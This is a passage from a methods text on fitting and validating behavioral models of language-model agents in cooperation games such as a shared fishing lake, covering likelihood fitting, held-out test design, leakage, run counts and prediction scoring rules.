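where $p_1$ and $p_H$ are the softmax probabilities in state $s$, including the repetition bias, from one-round and full planning, and $n$ is the number of actions. With eleven actions and a lapse rate of 5%, no action has a probability below about 0.45%, so a single odd move cannot ruin the fit.

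This rule still can't reproduce every habit. In the last round of the example, the value falls steadily with each contributed token, so the softmax probabilities must fall too. If a language model often contributes 5 tokens because 5 is half of 10, no value of $\beta$ will produce a peak at 5. The fives will instead distort the estimate of some other parameter, perhaps producing a spurious concern for the partner.

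### The likelihood and the posterior

For each row of the log, the program reconstructs the state, computes the action values for a candidate set of parameters, and looks up the probability of the action that the language model took. If it contributed 4 tokens and the candidate gives that action a probability of 0.3, the row contributes a factor of 0.3. The likelihood is the product over all $T$ rows:

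$$L(\theta,\psi)=P(a_1\mid s_1)\times P(a_2\mid s_2)\times\cdots\times P(a_T\mid s_T)$$

The probabilities depend on the preferences $\theta$ and on $\psi$, the five behavioral parameters $\beta$, $\delta$, $\omega$, $b$ and $\epsilon$. Each factor is a one-step prediction of the next action from the recorded history, even when the simulated agent plans five rounds ahead.

Abels and colleagues then combine the likelihood with prior distributions, which state how plausible each parameter value was before anyone saw the log:

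$$\text{posterior}(\theta,\psi)\;\propto\;L(\theta,\psi)\times\text{prior}(\theta)\times\text{prior}(\psi)$$

Fitting produces the joint posterior, a distribution over complete sets of parameters. The priors make all balances of money, equality and environment equally plausible, and they favor an agent that plans ahead and makes few errors. The prior mean is 20% for the lapse rate and 0.8 for the discount factor. The fit should therefore attribute choices to lapses or short planning only where the data support it.

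No formula gives this posterior directly, so the researchers draw samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program proposes a small change to the current parameters and computes the posterior again. It always accepts the new parameters if they are more probable, and otherwise accepts them with a probability that depends on how much less probable they are. The researchers start four such chains separately and check whether they settle on the same distribution.

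Each sample is one plausible agent. A simulation can draw a different sample for each run so that its predictions reflect the uncertainty of the fit, which a single best estimate would leave out. The researchers fit the eight free parameters separately for each combination of language model, persona and game, using roughly 4,000 decisions per combination.

### Selfishness or short planning

Two very different agents can fit the same log equally well. In a simplified game, a player can contribute up to 10 tokens, and each token contributed returns 0.6 tokens to each player in the next round. A selfish agent with full foresight contributes nothing, because it would lose 0.4 per token. An agent that weighs both players equally ($\theta_a = 0.5$) should contribute all 10, because the pair gains 0.2 per token. But if that agent considers only the current round, it counts the tokens it gives up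 and not the later return, so it also contributes nothing.

Changing the size or timing of the payment separates them. The table gives the contribution of each agent if it makes no errors.

| What each contributed token pays to both players | Selfish, full foresight | Equal weights, current round only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 tokens next round | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 tokens at once | 0 | 10 |
| 1.2 tokens next round | 10 | 0 |

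If the log contains only the situation in the top row, the estimate of $\theta_a$ depends on how much foresight the modeler assumes. If the modeler assumes full foresight, the fit will put $\theta_a$ low. If the modeler assumes that the agent looks only at the current round, any $\theta_a$ below 1 fits the zeros, because each token then looks to the agent like a pure loss that brings the partner no gain. Fitting the preferences first and the errors afterward would lock in the foresight assumption used in the first step. A joint fit instead leaves a wide range of $\theta_a$ in the posterior, paired with different amounts of foresight, which shows that the log isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

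Random errors cause a similar problem. A selfish agent that contributes a random number of tokens in 20% of its decisions and nothing in the rest contributes one token on average. Without a lapse rate, a fit can account for those tokens only by lowering the estimated precision or raising the estimated generosity. Joint fits also predicted held-out choices better than fits that assumed near-perfect maximizing.

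As in the Thurstonian model, the scale of the utilities is arbitrary, because doubling them and halving $\beta$ changes no probability. Forcing the weights to add up to 1 fixes the scale but makes raw precisions hard to compare across agents, because an agent with a small $\theta_m$ needs a larger $\beta$ to choose between payoffs as sharply as one with a large $\theta_m$. The ratios between weights are safer to compare.

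Abels and colleagues varied their 500 scenarios in ways that help separate the influences on a choice. The scenarios last from one to five rounds, and planning can't affect the choice in a final round, so that choice reflects only preference and error. Contributions help the environment in some public goods games and harm it in others, where concern for the partner and concern for the environment favor opposite choices.

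In the collective-risk game, the scenarios vary the probability and size of a loss. Suppose the partner's contribution leaves the pair 4 tokens short. If a shortfall brings a 90% risk of losing three quarters of a player's 10 tokens, the expected loss is 6.75 tokens, and even a selfish player should cover the gap. If it brings a 30% risk of losing half, the expected loss is only 1.5 tokens, and a player who still covers the gap probably cares about the partner or the environment.

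Repeating the same scenario also helps distinguish an agent that plans only sometimes from one with low precision. When planning and not planning lead to different actions, the first agent will split its choices between those two actions, while the second will spread its choices around the best one.

Even so, the researchers concede that joint estimation doesn't guarantee a unique separation between preferences and decision errors. This may not affect predictions in the situations that produced the log, since both agents in the table contribute nothing in the top row, but it matters when a simulation changes the conditions, which is usually the reason for building one.

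### Random utility without planning

The PBM requires the game's payoffs, its dynamics and the partner's rule as inputs. Many logs come from environments where the modeler lacks some of these, but a random-utility model can be fitted without them. Like the Thurstonian model for stated preferences, it adds random noise to each option's score and picks the option with the highest result, but its score is a weighted sum of features. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) instead of a normal one, the choice probabilities follow the softmax rule exactly.

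*Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang, 2025) applies this approach to networks of language models that answer a factual question and see one another's answers. At any time, each agent is right, wrong or undecided. The features include the agent's current answer, its neighbors' answers and the amount of computation it may use. Each row of the log records an agent's state before and after an interaction, and the weights come from ordinary logistic regression.

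The fit is fast and involves no planning calculations. To test it, the researchers fitted the first 150 interactions of a network of 100 Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite agents and predicted how the share of correct answers would change. The predicted and actual paths had an average correlation of 0.90. Simple counts of how often agents changed their answers, with no utility formula, reached 0.93, although the random-utility version did slightly better on a second measure. The formula added little accuracy in this test, but its main advantage is that one set of weights covers every combination of neighbors' answers, including those missing from the log.

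The disadvantage is that the feature weights depend on the conditions in the log. If a modeler halves the fish's regrowth rate, the PBM's program can compute new action values from the same preferences, but the feature weights don't change.

Adding a near-duplicate option also distorts the predictions of all softmax rules. If an agent is indifferent between a catch of 0 and a catch of 10 tons, each has a probability of 50%. Adding a catch of 10.1 tons with practically the same value raises the combined probability of the two large catches to 67%. Identical parameters would therefore give different predictions in the version of the lake with eight catch sizes and the version with whole numbers of tons. Where tests reveal this problem, Jain and colleagues suggest more elaborate versions of the rule, such as nested logit.

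### Level-k and quantal response

Using scripted partners removes a difficult problem for the PBM. In the lake, an agent's best catch depends on what four other agents are about to do, and it has not been told their rules. Models of strategic reasoning handle this by making an assumption about what each player expects of the others.

In a level-k model, a level-0 player follows a simple default without thinking about anyone else. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. In a cognitive-hierarchy model, each player instead expects the others to be a mixture of all lower levels. In the common Poisson version, one parameter $\tau$ gives the average level. *General Social Agents* (2025) reports that $\tau = 1.5$ often predicts human players well. This value puts about 22% of players at level 0, 33% at level 1 and 25% at level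 2. *CHBench* (2025) fits both kinds of model, with four levels, to language models.

These models need few parameters and can work with single-round choices, provided that different levels lead to different actions, which in many games they don't. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, give the example of two players who each claim part of a pool and get nothing if their combined claims exceed it. If a level-0 player claims 6 items out of 10, a level-1 player claims the remaining 4 and a level-2 player claims 6 again, so no amount of data from this game can separate level 0 from level 2.

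They therefore designed games in which up to ten levels have distinct actions. In one, players request a number from 50 to 70, receive that amount, and get a bonus of 24 if they request exactly 2 less than their opponent. A level-0 player requests 70, a level-1 player 68, a level-2 player 66, and so on.

Treating a fitted level as a fixed trait is risky, because the models' depth of reasoning depended on the game and on what they knew about the opponent. When the prompt described the opponent's level, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose the single correct action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game, for depths from one to ten. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41% to 54%, mostly because it stopped one level short. When the prompt instead gave 30 of the opponent's past moves, all four models scored above 80% in the number-request game but below 3% in a bargaining game.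 A modeler also has to choose the level-0 default, because every higher level depends on it. Zhang and Sarkar start from the highest request, whereas *General Social Agents* starts from a random one.

Quantal response equilibrium drops the levels. Every player follows a softmax rule and correctly expects the others to do the same:

$$\sigma_i(a)=\frac{\exp(\lambda\,U_i(a,\sigma_{-i}))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\lambda\,U_i(a',\sigma_{-i}))}$$

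Here $\sigma_i(a)$ is the probability that player $i$ takes action $a$, $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for the other players' probabilities, and $\lambda$ is the precision. Since each player's probabilities depend on everyone else's, the program has to search for a mutually consistent set. The model requires the payoffs and repeated choices from comparable situations. With a single free parameter, it predicts how interacting players will choose and how their choices will change when the payoffs change.

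Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested a version of this method on a bluffing game. Each player sees a private number from 1 to 6, claims that number or a higher one, and may challenge the other's claim. For the five language models with usable data, they compared how well different rules predicted whether a player with a low number would bluff in games not used for fitting.

A single bluffing rate fitted to each model, which ignores the payoffs, predicted these choices better than the quantal-response fit in every case. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 11% of the time, but the quantal-response model predicted its choices no better than a coin toss. The game's exact equilibrium did far worse than a coin toss for all five models, because it gave almost no probability to moves that the models often made.

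The test counts more against this fit than against quantal response in general, because the fitted utilities came from an earlier description of the game and didn't match its actual payoffs. The fit also replaced the equilibrium expectations with a fixed rule for updating beliefs about the opponent. Still, a constant rate is trivial to fit, and we can't claim that a strategic model explains the choices if it can't outperform one.

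### Matching aggregate outcomes

Sometimes the modeler has no log of individual decisions, only results such as how long the fish lasted. The modeler can still run the simulation with many parameter values and keep those whose results come closest to the real ones. The biosphere game study used this method to choose rule-based populations for GPT-5 mini, and the energy study compared Grok's reserve levels with those for seven discount factors.

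This method needs the least data and works with any runnable program, even one whose choice probabilities nobody can write down. It also measures fit by the agents' collective behavior, so a simulation can't score well by matching individual decisions if the simulated group diverges from the real one.

The number of runs in a full grid grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten values for each of the PBM's eight free parameters would make 100 million combinations, so modelers often try random combinations instead.

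Aggregates also discard most of the information that distinguishes agents. If five fishers each ask for 20 tons from a full lake, they empty it in the first month and get 20 tons each. If they each ask for 48 tons, the lake empties in the same month, and an equal division again gives them 20 tons each. A search that matches survival time and average catch will accept both groups, although their logged requests differ from the first decision.

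## Designing the held-out test

A fitted fisher gives a forecast for any lake, so before running the language model the modeler has to write down the claim being tested and the results that would refute it. The claim may concern a level, such as "60% of groups empty the lake within twelve months", in which case it needs a tolerance. If the tolerance is 10 percentage points, a true rate below 50% or above 70% refutes the claim.

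Many questions about AI failure need only a prediction of the direction of change, such as that slower regrowth makes more groups collapse. An unchanged or lower collapse rate refutes that prediction, even if the simulation predicted the rate correctly in one of the conditions. A threshold claim gives the point where failure begins. Suppose the simulation predicts that most groups survive if the remaining fish grow by at least 60% a month, and that most collapse if they grow more slowly. The modeler should test growth rates on both sides of 60%, since frequent collapses at 80% or frequent survival at 40% would refute the claim.

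Testing a claim about the mechanism requires a condition in which the proposed mechanism and a rival lead to different results. For example, telling the fishers the safe catch separates impatience from a misunderstanding of regrowth.

The outcome also has to depend on how the agents decide. In the harshest lake in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, the sustainable yield drops to 28 tons a month, while the five agents together need 35 tons to stay in the game. Fishing alone cannot support all five, whatever they decide, so predicting a shortfall there is not evidence that a simulation's decision rule is right.

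When two versions of a simulation share formulas, they can agree even if their agents decide differently, and this can be hard to spot. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of AI developers, benchmarks and users in which strategic decisions come from either written rules or language models. They measured how the gap between benchmark scores and user satisfaction changes when benchmarks keep their questions private. With 50 rule-based runs and 10 language-model runs per condition, the two versions agreed on the direction of change for 12 of 13 benchmarks. But Dave and colleagues point out that both versions use the same scoring formulas, so the comparison doesn't test them. In the rule-based runs, those formulas alone accounted for 93% to 96% of the change, so the agreement is weak evidence that the rules reproduce the language models' decisions.

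### Matching the two environments

The best way to match the environments is to run both kinds of agent in one program, as Dave and colleagues did. Only the source of each decision changes, so the possible states, legal actions, order of moves and stopping rule stay the same. The agents may still have different information, because a formula can use any variable in the program, whereas a language model has only its prompt and what it learned in training.

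Suppose the simulated fisher plans for exactly twelve months, but the prompt never mentions an end date. A group that knows the end date does best by taking 10 tons each a month for eleven months and emptying the lake in the twelfth, which yields 130 tons per agent instead of 120. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same optimum for its own shared-resource game. Language-model agents that don't know the end date have no reason to empty the lake in month twelve, so the simulation mispredicts that month because the prompt left out the end date. A modeler who fits the parameters to such runs may mistake the agents' restraint in the last month for concern for the others and set $a$ too high.

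Extra information can also make a simulation look better than it is. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) fitted small statistical surrogates to groups of language-model agents that repeatedly agree or disagree with a statement. Nearly all the surrogates used the group's average opinion, even for agents whose prompts showed only their neighbors' opinions. Itkin states this openly, and it is legitimate for forecasting, but a good forecast would not show that the agents respond to an average they never saw. Dave and colleagues instead use code to restrict which variables each actor can read.

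Small differences in the order of steps matter too. Suppose the group starts with a full lake and catches half the stock each month, after which the remaining stock grows by half. Ignoring rounding, the lake collapses in month 10 if the program checks the stock against the 5-ton limit right after the catch, and in month 11 if it checks after regrowth.

### What to hold out

A successful prediction is stronger evidence for the simulation when the test runs differ more from the calibration runs. The table lists the tests from weakest to strongest.

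| Held out | What a success supports |
|---|---|
| New repetitions of the same scenarios | The fit did not merely follow chance variation in the recorded runs |
| New starting states | The choice rule works at stocks missing from the data, in the same game |
| New scenarios, such as a different regrowth rate | The simulated agent responds correctly to changed conditions within the tested range |
| New group sizes or networks | The forecast still works when each agent affects more, fewer or different agents |
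| New partners | The simulated agent responds correctly to unfamiliar behavior |
| A new game | The parameters describe tendencies that are not tied to one set of rules |
| A new model or version | The parameters describe something that the models share |

This order is a rule of thumb, since switching to a slightly different game can matter less than a large change in regrowth rate. But tests near the top miss some serious failures. *General Social Agents*, which uses language models to predict people, describes a hypothetical experiment in which people divide $20 and give away $6 to $9. The instruction "offer a random amount between $6 and $9" would match these offers however the data were randomly split. It would be useless when people have only $5 to divide, whereas "be self-interested but fair" could work for both amounts.

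A test under the same conditions as the training data can favor a model that predicts worse under new conditions. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compares black-box algorithms with standard economic models at predicting the guaranteed sum that people consider as good as a given gamble. The black-box algorithms predicted better when the training and test data came from the same domain, such as one group of subjects, but the economic models predicted better in new domains. A modeler who wants to change the conditions in a simulation should therefore use a test that also changes them to choose between models.

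A success in one new game is also only one observation. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes Andrews and colleagues' proposal to train and test on many pairs of domains and estimate the error to expect in an unseen one. This requires that any of the observed domains could just as well have been the unseen one. *General Social Agents* meets this requirement by drawing its 1,500 test games at random from a defined family of 883,320, so the measured accuracy applies to the whole family, within sampling error.

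Changing several things at once in a held-out test makes a success more impressive but a failure harder to explain. One of Itkin's tests used new questions and new networks, and the new networks lacked the hostile links present in the old ones. Any of these changes could have caused a bad forecast.

When testing on a new language model, the modeler has to decide whether to refit the parameters. Keeping the old parameters tests whether the two models behave alike, while refitting, as Itkin did with two additional models, tests only whether the method works again. In either case, the modeler should record the exact model version. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, disclose that their DeepSeek runs used different model identifiers in two conditions that they compared, so any difference between those conditions may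 partly be a difference between models.

### Keeping test data out of the fit

Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the fit. Repeated runs of the same scenario are a common cause. If we held out a random quarter of the episodes that Abels and colleagues recorded, about 94% of the scenarios they ran ten times would have runs in both the training and test sets. A fit could then score well by memorizing the average choice in each scenario.

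Abels and colleagues avoided this by splitting the data by whole scenario. They divided the scenarios into four parts, fitted the model on three and tested it on the fourth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. Itkin similarly assigned each of 60 questions to the training, validation or test set and kept it there for every model, network and repetition.

The validation set is for choosing between versions of the simulation, such as one with exponential and one with hyperbolic discounting. If a modeler tries ten versions and reports the best score, part of that score is luck, even when all ten are fitted to other data. The modeler should pick the version on the validation set and use the test set only once, for the version picked. Pilot runs that check whether the prompt works should also stay out of the test set.

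The modeler then freezes the code, the fitted parameters, the forecasts, the scoring rule and the rules for excluding runs before the first test run. Otherwise the modeler could too easily find reasons afterward to exclude some runs or prefer another score. On September 14, 2026, Itkin froze the plan for a final experiment, including 28 comparisons, and then ran 192 new groups. The freeze used a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. The new runs did not confirm an earlier finding that past opinions improved the forecasts for one model and worsened them for another. Itkin kept the frozen plan private, whereas *General Social Agents* registered its experiments publicly, which lets outsiders check the date.

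### How many runs, and what counts as one

Five agents fishing for twelve months make 60 decisions, but these are far from 60 independent observations. One greedy catch lowers the stock that every agent faces next month. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, the design effect:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(n-1)$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations in a cluster, such as a run, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations. At a correlation of 0.3, a cluster of 60 decisions has a design effect of 18.7, so it provides about as much information as three independent decisions.

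Zheng and colleagues measured this dependence in groups of eight copies of one model. After 30 rounds of conversation about a budget, the copies had changed their answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire more than copies that had not conversed. That change doesn't by itself show that the copies depended on one another, and copies that wrote alone for 30 rounds showed much of the same drift. Better evidence comes from the correlations within groups, which ranged from slightly negative to about 0.13. This gives a design effect of up to 1.91, so eight agents could provide as little information as about four independent agents. Zheng and colleagues recommend counting each interacting group as a single observation, which is the safe choice when agents share the fish stock of one lake.

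Many experiments are small when counted in runs. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses five GovSim runs per condition. If all five groups survive, the 95% interval for the true survival rate has a lower bound of 48%. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) uses 30 runs, and 30 survivals in 30 runs would raise that bound to 88%. When Zheng and colleagues compared three runs with three others, their exact test could not give a p-value below 0.10, however large the difference.

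Repeating a scenario is less useful than adding a new one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right)$$

There are now $n$ scenarios with $K$ runs each. $\text{Var}(x)$ is the variation between scenarios, and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ is the average variation between runs of the same scenario. More runs per scenario reduce only the second term's contribution to the standard error. Suppose the scenarios' true collapse rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, as success rates are in one of Miller's examples. With 200 runs in total, running 200 scenarios once each gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, while running 20 scenarios ten times each gives 7.1 points.

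Some repetitions are still needed to estimate the noise floor, the error that remains even for a perfect simulation. Miller advises against lowering the language model's temperature to reduce this noise, because a lower temperature changes the behavior under study and can increase the variation between scenarios.

A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the data, should likewise redraw whole scenarios with all their runs. The Python library *evalci* (2026) has a function for this. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters (here, scenarios) as the usual minimum for such methods and warns that with 11 to 20, tests with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% actually have a rate of 8% to 12%.

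The number of runs needed also depends on the type of claim. A modeler needs about 370 independent runs to estimate a collapse rate near 60% to within 5 percentage points, but only 20 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 60%.

### Invalid replies

A language model sometimes answers without a usable action. In a one-player game the modeler can drop that decision, but when players fish from a shared lake, the missing catch affects how many fish are left for everyone the next month, and a default catch of zero would look like restraint.

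When a reply had the wrong format, Itkin discarded the whole run without repairing or retrying the reply. In one experiment, ten of the 440 planned runs failed, all in the condition where the prompt gave the group's average opinion. Failures concentrated in one condition can bias a comparison between conditions. In later experiments, when a connection failed and no reply arrived, Itkin reran the group from the same starting point and kept the failed attempt on file. Rerunning after a lost connection but not after a malformed reply is sensible, because only the malformed reply is part of the model's behavior.

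### A test plan for the lake

The plan below tests whether a calibrated simulation predicts the effect of slower regrowth. Hard-coded fishers cannot take part in conversations between agents, so the plan uses the version of GovSim in *Theory of Scene*, which removes them. The numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Main claim | When monthly regrowth falls from 100% to 50% of the remaining fish, the share of groups that collapse rises by at least 10 points |
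| Mechanism claim | Groups collapse from impatience, so stating the safe catch lowers the collapse rate by less than 10 points |
| Environment | Five agents, twelve months; private, simultaneous requests of 0 to 100 whole tons; if requests exceed the stock, each agent gets a proportional share; collapse if the stock is below 5 tons after regrowth |
| Information for both kinds of agent | All the rules above, the lake's capacity, the regrowth rate, the current stock and all past catches |
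| Language model | One recorded version, with a fixed prompt, temperature and reasoning setting |
| Simulated fisher | Fitted $a$, discounting and choice precision; expects others to repeat their last catches, with a fitted guess for the first month |
| Lakes | 100 drawn at random, with capacities of 60 to 100 tons and starting stocks from half full to full |
| Calibration | 30 lakes for fitting and 10 for choosing between exponential and hyperbolic discounting; one run each at 100% regrowth |
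| Test | The other 60 lakes, each run once at 100% regrowth, once at 50%, and once at 50% with the safe catch in the prompt |
| Noise floor | Nine more runs of ten test lakes at 50% regrowth |
| Forecast | 1,000 simulated runs per test lake and condition, frozen with the code and this plan before the first test run |
| Baseline | The collapse rate does not change between conditions |
| Verdict | A 95% interval from redrawing whole lakes: support if all of it fits the claim, refutation if none of it does, otherwise unresolved |
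| Invalid replies | Resend the prompt up to twice, then end the run; a verdict stands only if it is the same when all such runs count as collapses and when all count as survivals |

The plan needs 310 runs with the language model and at most 18,600 valid replies. All the calibration runs use 100% regrowth, so the main test covers new lakes and a new regrowth rate. A success would not extend to other group sizes or other language models.

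Suppose the frozen forecast is that the collapse rate rises from 20% to 60%. If the real groups show that rise, its 95% interval runs from about 24 to 56 points, which supports the main claim. If the rate rises only to 40%, the interval runs from about 4 to 36 points, so the direction is clear but the claim is unresolved. If the rate stays at 20%, the interval runs from about −14 to 14 points, and the claim is still unresolved. Only a fall of several points would refute the claim, so a modeler who expects a small effect would need more lakes. These intervals assume that runs in different conditions are independent. Using the same lakes in each condition will usually narrow the intervals, because some lakes are harder to sustain at any regrowth rate.

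The plan can refute a proposed mechanism more easily than it can confirm one. If stating the safe catch lowers the collapse rate from 60% to 30%, the interval for the drop is about 13 to 47 points, and impatience alone cannot explain the collapses. The fishers may have misunderstood regrowth, or the stated number may have helped them settle on the same catch. Separating these two explanations would take another condition. If the collapse rate doesn't change, the interval still includes drops of up to about 18 points. Confirming that the drop is below 10 points would take more than 180 lakes.

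## Scoring predictions against recorded runs

The lake plan compares one number per condition, the share of groups that collapse. A fitted agent also gives a probability for every action, and a simulated group has a whole history. There are several ways to compare these with recorded runs, and they can rank the simulations differently.

Suppose a language model faces the same decision in a public goods game 100 times. It contributes nothing 5 times, 5 tokens 70 times and 10 tokens 25 times. A hard-coded agent fitted to other runs gives these actions probabilities of 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. A near-deterministic maximizer gives them probabilities of 0.001, 0.998 and 0.001.

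### Scores for single choices

Top-choice accuracy is the share of decisions in which the language model took the action with the highest predicted probability. Both agents assign the highest probability to contributing 5 tokens, so both score 70%. Yet a simulation using the maximizer's probabilities would contain almost no contributions of 0 or 10 tokens, which the language model makes 30% of the time. Top-choice accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on which action is predicted to be most likely.

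Log loss depends on the probability $p_t(a_t)$ that the agent gave to the recorded action $a_t$ in each of $n$ decisions:

$$\text{log loss}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p_t(a_t)$$

The fitted agent's log loss is 0.05 × 2.303 + 0.70 × 0.511 + 0.25 × 1.204, or 0.774. The maximizer's is 2.074. Giving each action a probability of one third would score 1.099, so the maximizer does worse than uniform guessing despite its 70% accuracy. Almost all of its loss comes from the 30 choices to which it assigned a probability near zero, each with a loss of 6.9.

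The weakness of log loss is that tiny probabilities can dominate it. If the maximizer had given the two rarer actions one chance in a million each, its log loss would double to 4.14, though a simulation would look much the same. Predicting zero probability for a recorded action makes the loss infinite, so programs usually set a minimum probability. Itkin sets it at $10^{-12}$, and a recorded action given that probability adds 27.6 to the total loss, as much as 36 average decisions by the fitted agent.

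The Brier score avoids this problem by using squared differences. With $y_t(a)$ equal to 1 for the recorded action and 0 for the others, it is

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_a\big(p_t(a)-y_t(a)\big)^2$$

The Brier score for a single decision is at most 2. The fitted agent scores 0.460, the maximizer 0.598 and uniform guessing 0.667, so the maximizer now beats uniform guessing. But the Brier score hardly distinguishes a probability of 1% from one of 0.01%. If the failure under study is a rare action, such as emptying the lake, that difference may be the most important one.

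Neither score takes the order of the actions into account. Suppose the language model contributes 10 tokens, and two predictors both gave that action 0.30. The first put 0.60 on 5 tokens and 0.10 on 0, and the second did the reverse. Their log losses and Brier scores are equal, although the first was closer. The ranked probability score (RPS) compares cumulative probabilities instead:

$$\text{RPS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_k\big(P_t(a\le k)-\mathbf{1}\{a_t\le k\}\big)^2$$

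Here $k$ runs over every action except the highest, and $\mathbf{1}\{a_t\le k\}$ is 1 if the recorded action was $k$ or lower and 0 otherwise. The first predictor scores 0.50 and the second 0.85. This leniency toward near misses is a drawback when neighboring actions have very different consequences, as when a contribution falls one token short of the threshold in the collective-risk game.

Calibration error measures whether stated probabilities match frequencies. If an agent often gives some action a probability of about 60%, the language model should take that action in about 60% of those cases. Abels and colleagues sort the predictions for each action into ten bins of equal width, then compare the average prediction $\bar p_{ab}$ with the observed frequency $\bar y_{ab}$ for action $a$ in bin $b$. They weight the bins by the number of predictions $n_{ab}$ in them and average over the $A$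 actions:

$$\text{calibration error}=\frac{1}{A}\sum_a\sum_b\frac{n_{ab}}{n}\,\big|\bar p_{ab}-\bar y_{ab}\big|$$

In the token example the fitted agent is off by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05, for an average of 0.067. But a predictor with no calibration error can still be useless. Suppose an agent always contributes 10 in the first round and 0 in the last, and the data contain equal numbers of first and last rounds. A predictor that always gives each action a 50% probability is perfectly calibrated, even though it makes the same prediction for both rounds.

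| Predictor | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score | RPS | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded frequencies | 70% | 0.746 | 0.445 | 0.235 | 0 |
| Fitted agent | 70% | 0.774 | 0.460 | 0.240 | 0.067 |
| Near-deterministic maximizer | 70% | 2.074 | 0.598 | 0.299 | 0.199 |
| Uniform guessing | 33% | 1.099 | 0.667 | 0.322 | 0.244 |

Abels and colleagues also compare the consequences of predicted and recorded choices. They compute the average payoff to each player, the payoff gap and the environmental effect, scale each by its possible range, and take the Euclidean distance between the two sets of averages. The distance shows whether prediction errors affect these outcomes, but errors can cancel out in the averages. The fitted agent and the language model both contribute exactly 6 tokens on average, even though all three of the fitted agent's probabilities are wrong.

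### The noise floor and completeness

If we treat the recorded frequencies in the token example as the true probabilities, the noise floor is the log loss of a perfect model, 0.746. The best possible improvement on uniform guessing is therefore 1.099 − 0.746 = 0.353. The fitted agent improves on uniform guessing by 1.099 − 0.774 = 0.325, which is 92% of the best possible improvement.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, introduced this share as a way to judge economic models:

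$$\text{completeness}=\frac{L_{\text{baseline}}-L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{baseline}}-L_{\text{floor}}}$$

where $L$ is the error under any chosen score. The maximizer's completeness is −277% under log loss but 31% under the Brier score, so a reported completeness means little unless the paper also names the score.

Their examples show why raw error can mislead. In one, they predicted the guaranteed sums that 179 students considered as good as each of 50 gambles. Cumulative prospect theory, a standard model of choice under risk, had a mean squared error of 67.38. Because the students disagreed with one another, even the best possible prediction for each gamble had an error of 65.58. The baseline's error was 103.81, so the theory was 95% complete. In another test, a cognitive-hierarchy model mispredicted 49% of people's moves in one set of games and 44% in a second set. Moves in the second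 set were easier to predict, and the model's completeness was about the same in both, at 68% and 67%.

To estimate the floor, Fudenberg and colleagues built a lookup table with one row per gamble or game, each holding the best single prediction from the training data, and measured the table's error on other data. This works well with many observations per row. The token example takes a shortcut by computing the floor from the same 100 choices that the floor describes, which makes it about 0.01 too low. With only ten repetitions, it would be about 0.1 too low on average, several times the gap between the fitted agent and the floor. Where situations rarely repeat, a flexible learning algorithm can replace the table, although its error may be well above the true floor. In the gambling data, the error from averaging many decision trees was within 0.07 of the table's error.

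The floor also depends on the information given to the predictor. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by some of their answers and built a table for each group, the error on a comparable test fell to 55.45, because some of the apparent noise had come from differences between people. Similarly, if a modeler pools 100 runs from two prompt wordings, differences between the wordings will look like noise. The repeated runs used to measure the floor should therefore share the exact prompt, history and settings.

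A flexible enough model can match almost any record, so *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) pairs completeness with restrictiveness, which measures how badly a model fits artificial behavior. For the lake, a modeler could invent fishers who follow arbitrary rules and fit $a$ and $\gamma$ to their behavior. If the formula fits these fishers as well as it fits GPT-4o, its good fit to GPT-4o is weak evidence that GPT-4o weighs the others' catch and the future as the formula assumes.

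### Baselines

Completeness also depends on the baseline. Suppose that across all scenarios the language model contributes 0 tokens in 20% of decisions, 5 in 50% and 10 in 30%. Predicting these overall frequencies every time gives a log loss of 0.867 in the token example. Using this baseline instead of uniform guessing lowers the fitted agent's completeness from 92% to 77%.

Since each baseline leaves out something different, a test should include several.

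| Baseline | What beating it shows |
|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | The predictions contain some information |
| Overall action frequencies | The simulated agent responds to its situation |
| Repeat the last action | It predicts when behavior changes |
| Use only the agent's own state | Information about the other agents helps |
| Maximize assumed preferences, with a fitted error rate | The fitted preferences improve on the assumed ones |

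Predicting that an agent will repeat its last action is hard to beat when behavior changes slowly. But in its plain form, this rule gives every other action a probability of zero, so its log loss depends almost entirely on the minimum probability the programmer chose to replace those zeros. Itkin acknowledges this and does not treat the rule as a calibrated source of probabilities. A fairer version estimates from the training data how often agents repeat themselves and spreads the remaining probability over the other actions.

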